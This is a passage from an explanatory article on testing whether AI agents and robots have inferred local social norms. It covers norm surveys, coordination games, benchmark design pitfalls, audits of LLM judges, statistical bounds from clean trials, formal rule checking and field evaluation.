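| Learning what sanctioning has in common across groups | Many groups with different norms, and tests on kinds of norm left out of training |
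| Finding and questioning a reliable source | Someone who can answer, and a penalty for needless questions |
| Separating deliberate departures from mistakes, and telling the user what a norm will cost | Cases where the user's wishes conflict with the group's norms |

The agenda also proposes two measures. The first is how much worse an agent does than one that already knows the norms, averaged over many groups. In NormGym, the gap in joint success was about 47 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training that improves inference should shrink this gap, but the gap can't close completely if the only way to discover a rule is to break it.

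The second measure counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a fully informed, compliant agent would. It includes acts that nobody punishes, because an agent trained only to avoid penalties could learn to jump the queue wherever people don't object. Calculating it requires knowing the true norm, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a real setting such as a café.

Under the agenda, new panels chosen by a community would also supply some of the missing data. They would write standards, publish examples and reward models for training, and answer agents' questions about unclear cases. A retailers' association might use a panel to decide how purchasing agents should respond to political pressure over suppliers. A community is unlikely to convene a panel on how loudly people may talk in one train carriage, so an agent would still have to learn that norm from the passengers.

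## Testing whether an agent has inferred the norm

To find out whether the café robot has understood the queue, a tester needs a correct answer to compare its behaviour with. A simulated test comes with one because its designers wrote the norm, but a real café does not. If the tester writes down whatever seems right, the test will measure agreement with one person, who may never have queued there.

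### Finding out what the norm is

Watching customers gives only part of the answer, because a habit can look the same as a norm. The tester also has to ask people, and one question is not enough. Bicchieri separates three beliefs that can come apart. For phone calls on a quiet train, a tester could ask each passenger:

- How many people in this carriage would make a call here? (the empirical expectation)
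- Do you think it is wrong to make a call here? (a personal belief)
- How many people in this carriage would say it is wrong? (the normative expectation)

Bicchieri predicts that people will act on what they think others believe, even when they privately disagree. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people are in this position, as some women who wear a veil may be. Suppose 30 of 100 passengers object to short phone calls, but the typical passenger guesses that 80 do. Nobody calls, yet an answer key based on private opinions would list calls as acceptable.

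The tester should also ask whether people would stay quiet if half the carriage were on the phone, to separate a social norm from habits and moral rules. Bicchieri adds that people differ in how many others must comply before they do, so there may be no single point at which the norm lapses.

In a survey, people can exaggerate how considerate they are without penalty. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), addressed this by paying participants to match each other's answers. Participants read about a situation and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in the session. The best strategy was therefore to report what others would see as the shared standard,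 rather than one's own opinion.

They tried this with 199 people and two versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with a stranger. In one version, the decider starts with $10 and may give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the decider may give or take. Giving $2 in the first version and taking $3 in the second both leave the decider with $8 and the stranger with $2. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings averaged −0.44 for giving $2 and −0.67 for taking $3. The method therefore detects how people judge an action as well as its outcome. A test of queuing norms needs to do this, because a customer who pushes in and one whom everyone waves in can end up in the same place in line.

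For the café, a tester could show people a photograph and have them rate joining the back of the line, going to the counter for a lid, and standing beside the man with the menu. The tester must also tell them whose ratings to try to match, because regulars at one café may have a norm that the rest of the country lacks. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked about tipping and punctuality, and had participants try to match the ratings of either someone from the same university or someone born in the same country.

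Whether the raters have a stake in the outcome may matter less. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that deciders, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings in a dictator game, though dividing money in a laboratory is very different from losing a place in a queue. The economist Robert Schmidt also used matching games to measure descriptive norms, and the average responses accurately predicted how the population behaved.

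The game has two weaknesses. Fallucchi and Nosenzo, in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, point out that raters might match each other without relying on the norm, for example by choosing whichever option stands out. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating for this reason. The payment also discourages raters from reporting minority views. If commuters outnumber families on the train, a parent who wants the money will report the commuters' norm. The separate questions can reveal such a minority, so it makes sense to use both methods.

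### When raters disagree

Averages can hide disagreement. Two actions in Krupka and Weber's first version have nearly the same mean rating:

| | Mean | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $4 of the $10 | 0.14 | 3% | 30% | 61% | 7% |
| Give all $10 | 0.18 | 26% | 13% | 18% | 43% |

Most people agree that giving $4 is somewhat appropriate, but they split between the two ends of the scale on giving everything away. The mean ratings are similar, so an answer key that stored only the means would treat the two actions alike.

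When people disagree about the right behavior in a test scene, the tester should first find out why. If they can't tell whether a man holding a menu is in the queue, the tester should add a detail that makes this clear. If commuters and families give different answers, each group needs its own answer key. If people still disagree after both checks, there may be no settled norm to infer, and it would be unfair to fail a robot for siding with the minority.

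When people disagree about the right action, one option is to score the agent by how often it matches a randomly chosen person, as the SocialNav-SUB test of crowded scenes does. If people split 60 to 40, no agent can score above 60%, so the tester should publish that ceiling with the score. Another option is to accept either action and give extra credit for asking. Some papers, including SNIC, drop contested scenes. This makes the scores easier to interpret but removes the cases where a robot would most need to recognise that people disagree.

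### Ruling out false success

Even with a good answer key, an agent can pass for the wrong reason. Each of these designs excludes a different one:

| Test design | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The agent can finish the task with or without a violation | The scene left no way to break the norm |
| Two scenes differ in a single cue | The agent behaves the same way everywhere |
| The norm is arbitrary | The agent remembered the norm from its training |
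| The agent also faces the scene without demonstrations | Its usual manner happened to fit |
| People share a habit that nobody enforces | The agent copied everything it saw |
| The test moves to a new layout | The agent memorised a route |

NormGym shows how to build the first design. Li and colleagues placed starting points and goals so that the direct route conflicts with the norm. If the norm forbids leaving by the bottom door, the newcomer's seat is closest to that door. They also ran two scripted planners. The one that ignored the norm finished every task but broke the norm every time, while the one that knew the norm finished every task without breaking it. The first result makes it unlikely that a language model would follow the norm by luck, and the second shows that its failures don't come from impossible tasks.

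NormAct holds the scene fixed and changes the prompt, which measures how much a hint helps. To test whether an agent responds to the scene itself, a tester would hold the prompt fixed and change one cue in the scene. For example, two pictures could show the same five people standing in a line, facing the counter in one and the toilet door in the other. The robot should wait in the first and walk up to the counter in the second. If passing requires getting both right, a robot that sees norms everywhere and always waits would score zero, though it would get half of the individual scenes right. A robot that guesses at random would pass a quarter of the pairs.

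An agent can't pass a test of arbitrary norms by recalling norms it already knows, but it might still pass by guessing. In a room with three exits, an agent that picks one at random obeys "leave by the left door" a third of the time. A tester therefore needs many norms and should compare the agent's score with the score expected from random guessing.

Winiarek and colleagues ran LoSoNA's no-demonstration control on only one Gemini model, and only while choosing the chats. Other models have different default styles, and a terse one might answer "yes" or "no" without having inferred the group's norm. Some of the 47% that Claude Fable 5 scored with a plain prompt may come from such coincidences. Running every model with and without the demonstrations would settle this, since the difference between the two scores would measure what the model got from them.

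A test that includes a distracting habit should record separately whether the agent follows the norm and whether it copies the habit. NormGym's version recorded only whether the agent followed the norm.

Testing an agent in new layouts can reveal memorised routes that an overall average would hide. One of NormGym's trial-and-error networks scored 44% on access norms in the café where it trained and 8% elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same norms fell from 69% to 44%, while its score on norms about how and when to move rose from 45% to 58%. Each figure rests on only 33 or 36 episodes, so the rise may be noise, but it would have masked the fall in an overall score.

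### Automatic scoring

When a norm is built into a simulator, a program can score every move. NormGym encodes "leave through the left door" as the condition that if an agent's next square is an exit, it must be the left exit. Conversation is harder to score, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and have people check a sample of its decisions.

In NormAct, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to interpret what agents said in four of the eleven tasks. A single human annotator checked 240 outputs and agreed with the automatic score on 238, but could see which model had produced each output and which hint it had received. The audit did not cover the other seven tasks.

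The annotator also applied the same criteria as the scorer, so the audit could not reveal a bad criterion. Some of the criteria do seem bad. In the task where a thirsty guest visits a friend's house, the published rule fails any agent that picks up an object, even if it asked for a drink and was given permission to take it. In the task about giving way, which a program scores without a language model, an agent passes if it speaks to the other person before taking the toy, even if it only says "Move!"

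LoSoNA's audit found more disagreement. A human auditor and the Gemini judge agreed on 85 of 100 replies, and their totals imply this breakdown:

| | Judge: followed the norm | Judge: broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Human: followed the norm | 26 | 12 |
| Human: broke the norm | 3 | 59 |

If the judge and the human had each passed the same number of replies but picked them at random, they would have agreed about 55% of the time, so 85% agreement is good but less impressive than it sounds. If the human is right, the judge rejects almost a third of the replies that follow the norm, and LoSoNA's scores are somewhat too low. Winiarek and colleagues also scored the replies with Claude Opus 4.8 and found the same main pattern.

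NormGym's judge rated how closely each stated belief matched the true norm, from 1 to 7. Thirty people then each reviewed ten of its ratings. On a five-point scale of agreement, their median answer was 4 ("agree"), and they disagreed with 13.7% of the ratings. But they saw the judge's score and reasons before answering, which probably made them more likely to agree. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under test. These problems weaken the findings about how beliefs change, but they don't affect the joint success scores, which come from the simulator.

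A stronger check would have several people score the outputs without seeing the judge's answer, then compare how closely they agree with each other and how closely they agree with the judge. This would still miss errors that the people and the judge share. For example, if neither knows that regulars at a café leave the stool by the till for an elderly customer, both will pass a robot that blocks the stool.

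### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the robot completes 300 independent errands without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

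| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the robot works and how serious a violation is. At 200 errands a day, a 1% rate means two daily violations, which a café might tolerate for queue-jumping but not for knocking people over.

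The trials must also be independent. NormGym tests each norm in three episodes with the same learned hypothesis. If the three always succeeded or failed together, the 150 episodes would count as only 50 independent trials, and a perfect score would give a bound of 5.8% instead of 2.0%. A scorer that misses one violation in five would also raise the bound, from 1.0% to about 1.2% for 300 trials.

The bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. Suppose the queue bends round a pillar in 5% of the robot's real errands, and the robot always gets this wrong. If the tester used only straight queues, the robot could pass all 300 trials and still violate the norm on 5% of its real errands. Running 3,000 more trials with straight queues would not reveal the problem. If the tester had drawn 300 errands at random from the robot's real work, the chance of missing every bent queue would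 have been about one in five million.

Random sampling is less useful for rare situations that matter a lot, such as someone fainting in the queue, so a tester has to stage these and report the results separately. The calculation also no longer holds when the norm changes or the robot moves to a café with different customers.

### Checking written norms

Once a norm is written down, software can check compliance far more thoroughly than a few hundred trials could. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) expresses norms in terms of roles, actions and objects, such as "a buyer must pay a seller" or "the customer pays before the waiter serves". A separate step, called grounding, specifies which person or robot has each role and which physical objects the norm refers to. A program can then check whether a sequence of events complies. The same norm works in another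 shop with a new grounding, but the check is reliable only if that grounding is correct. If the robot wrongly gives the man with the menu the role of last customer, it can stand in the wrong place and still pass the check.

Another approach uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each rule has a trigger, a response and often a time limit, and it can list exceptions after the word "unless". Two rules for the traveller's assistant might be:

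- `when CallRequested then PlaceCall within 2 minutes`
- `when CallRequested and carriageQuiet then not PlaceCall within 10 minutes`

In a quiet carriage, the assistant cannot obey both rules. Software can find such conflicts before the assistant is used, and can also find redundant rules. The designer could fix this conflict by adding `unless carriageQuiet` to the first rule. Given a model of the assistant's software, a model checker can then look for any sequence of events in which the assistant would break a rule. If it finds none, the assistant follows the rules in every case in the model, including combinations that testers would not have thought to try.

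The real train may differ from the model, so designers can add a run-time monitor, a program that checks events against the rules while the agent works. It can block a forbidden call before the agent places it. If the norm requires an action by a deadline, the monitor can warn as the deadline approaches, but it can confirm a violation only after the deadline passes. The monitor also depends on sensors. If `carriageQuiet` means "below 50 decibels", a noisy tunnel could switch the norm off while the passengers still expect silence.

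None of these tools can show that the designer wrote down the right norm. If passengers accept short calls but hate speakerphones, an assistant that never breaks the two rules above is still following the wrong norm. Only the passengers can reveal that, through the surveys and matching games described above or through their reactions. Formal checking is therefore most useful after that work, when a tester can use it to find out whether a failure came from the rules or from the agent.

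### Testing robots in public places

A robot can pass every simulated test and still annoy people because its motors whine or it hesitates in doorways. In 2023, Anthony Francis and colleagues proposed eight principles for evaluating robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competence, understanding others, proactivity and responding to context. They also gave guidelines for choosing measurements, scenarios, datasets and simulators, so that teams could compare their results.

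Collisions, travel time and distance from people are easy to measure, but these measures can miss a broken norm. When passengers snatched their bags out of the airport cleaning robot's way, its log might have recorded a clear path. Researchers can use video to count such adjustments, including detours and people stepping back, though it can't always show whether anyone minded.

To test whether an agent has inferred a norm, researchers ask people about its behaviour, and the result can depend on whom they ask. In the South Korean lift study, for example, queue-jumping reliably lowered ratings when people judged it as bystanders, but not when they judged it as customers. Interviewing only people who stop to look at a robot is also misleading, because anyone who dislikes it has probably walked on. A fairer method is to approach, say, every tenth person who comes within three metres and record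 how many refuse to answer.

The questions can follow the passenger survey. A researcher could ask bystanders what the robot did, whether it bothered them, and whether they think most people there would say it should have acted differently. Someone who says "it didn't bother me, but you're not supposed to do that here" has reported a norm that a satisfaction score would miss. The interviews should happen within minutes of the encounter, and again some weeks later, when the robot is no longer a novelty.

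Counting complaints is a poor way to test whether an agent has inferred a norm. In Milgram's study of queues, people objected to an intruder standing in front of them in only about half of the queues, and filing a complaint takes more effort than saying "excuse me". If one in fifty offended people complains, a robot that offends 100 people has a 13% chance of receiving no complaints.

Field tests also impose on people who never agreed to take part. A team can reduce this by first having a person drive the robot while its software records what it would have done. Where the software's choice differs from the driver's, the team can show the scene to local people and ask which action was right. This finds many mistakes before the robot makes them in public, but it can't show how people would have reacted to the software's choices, so the robot eventually has to join a real queue under its own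 control.
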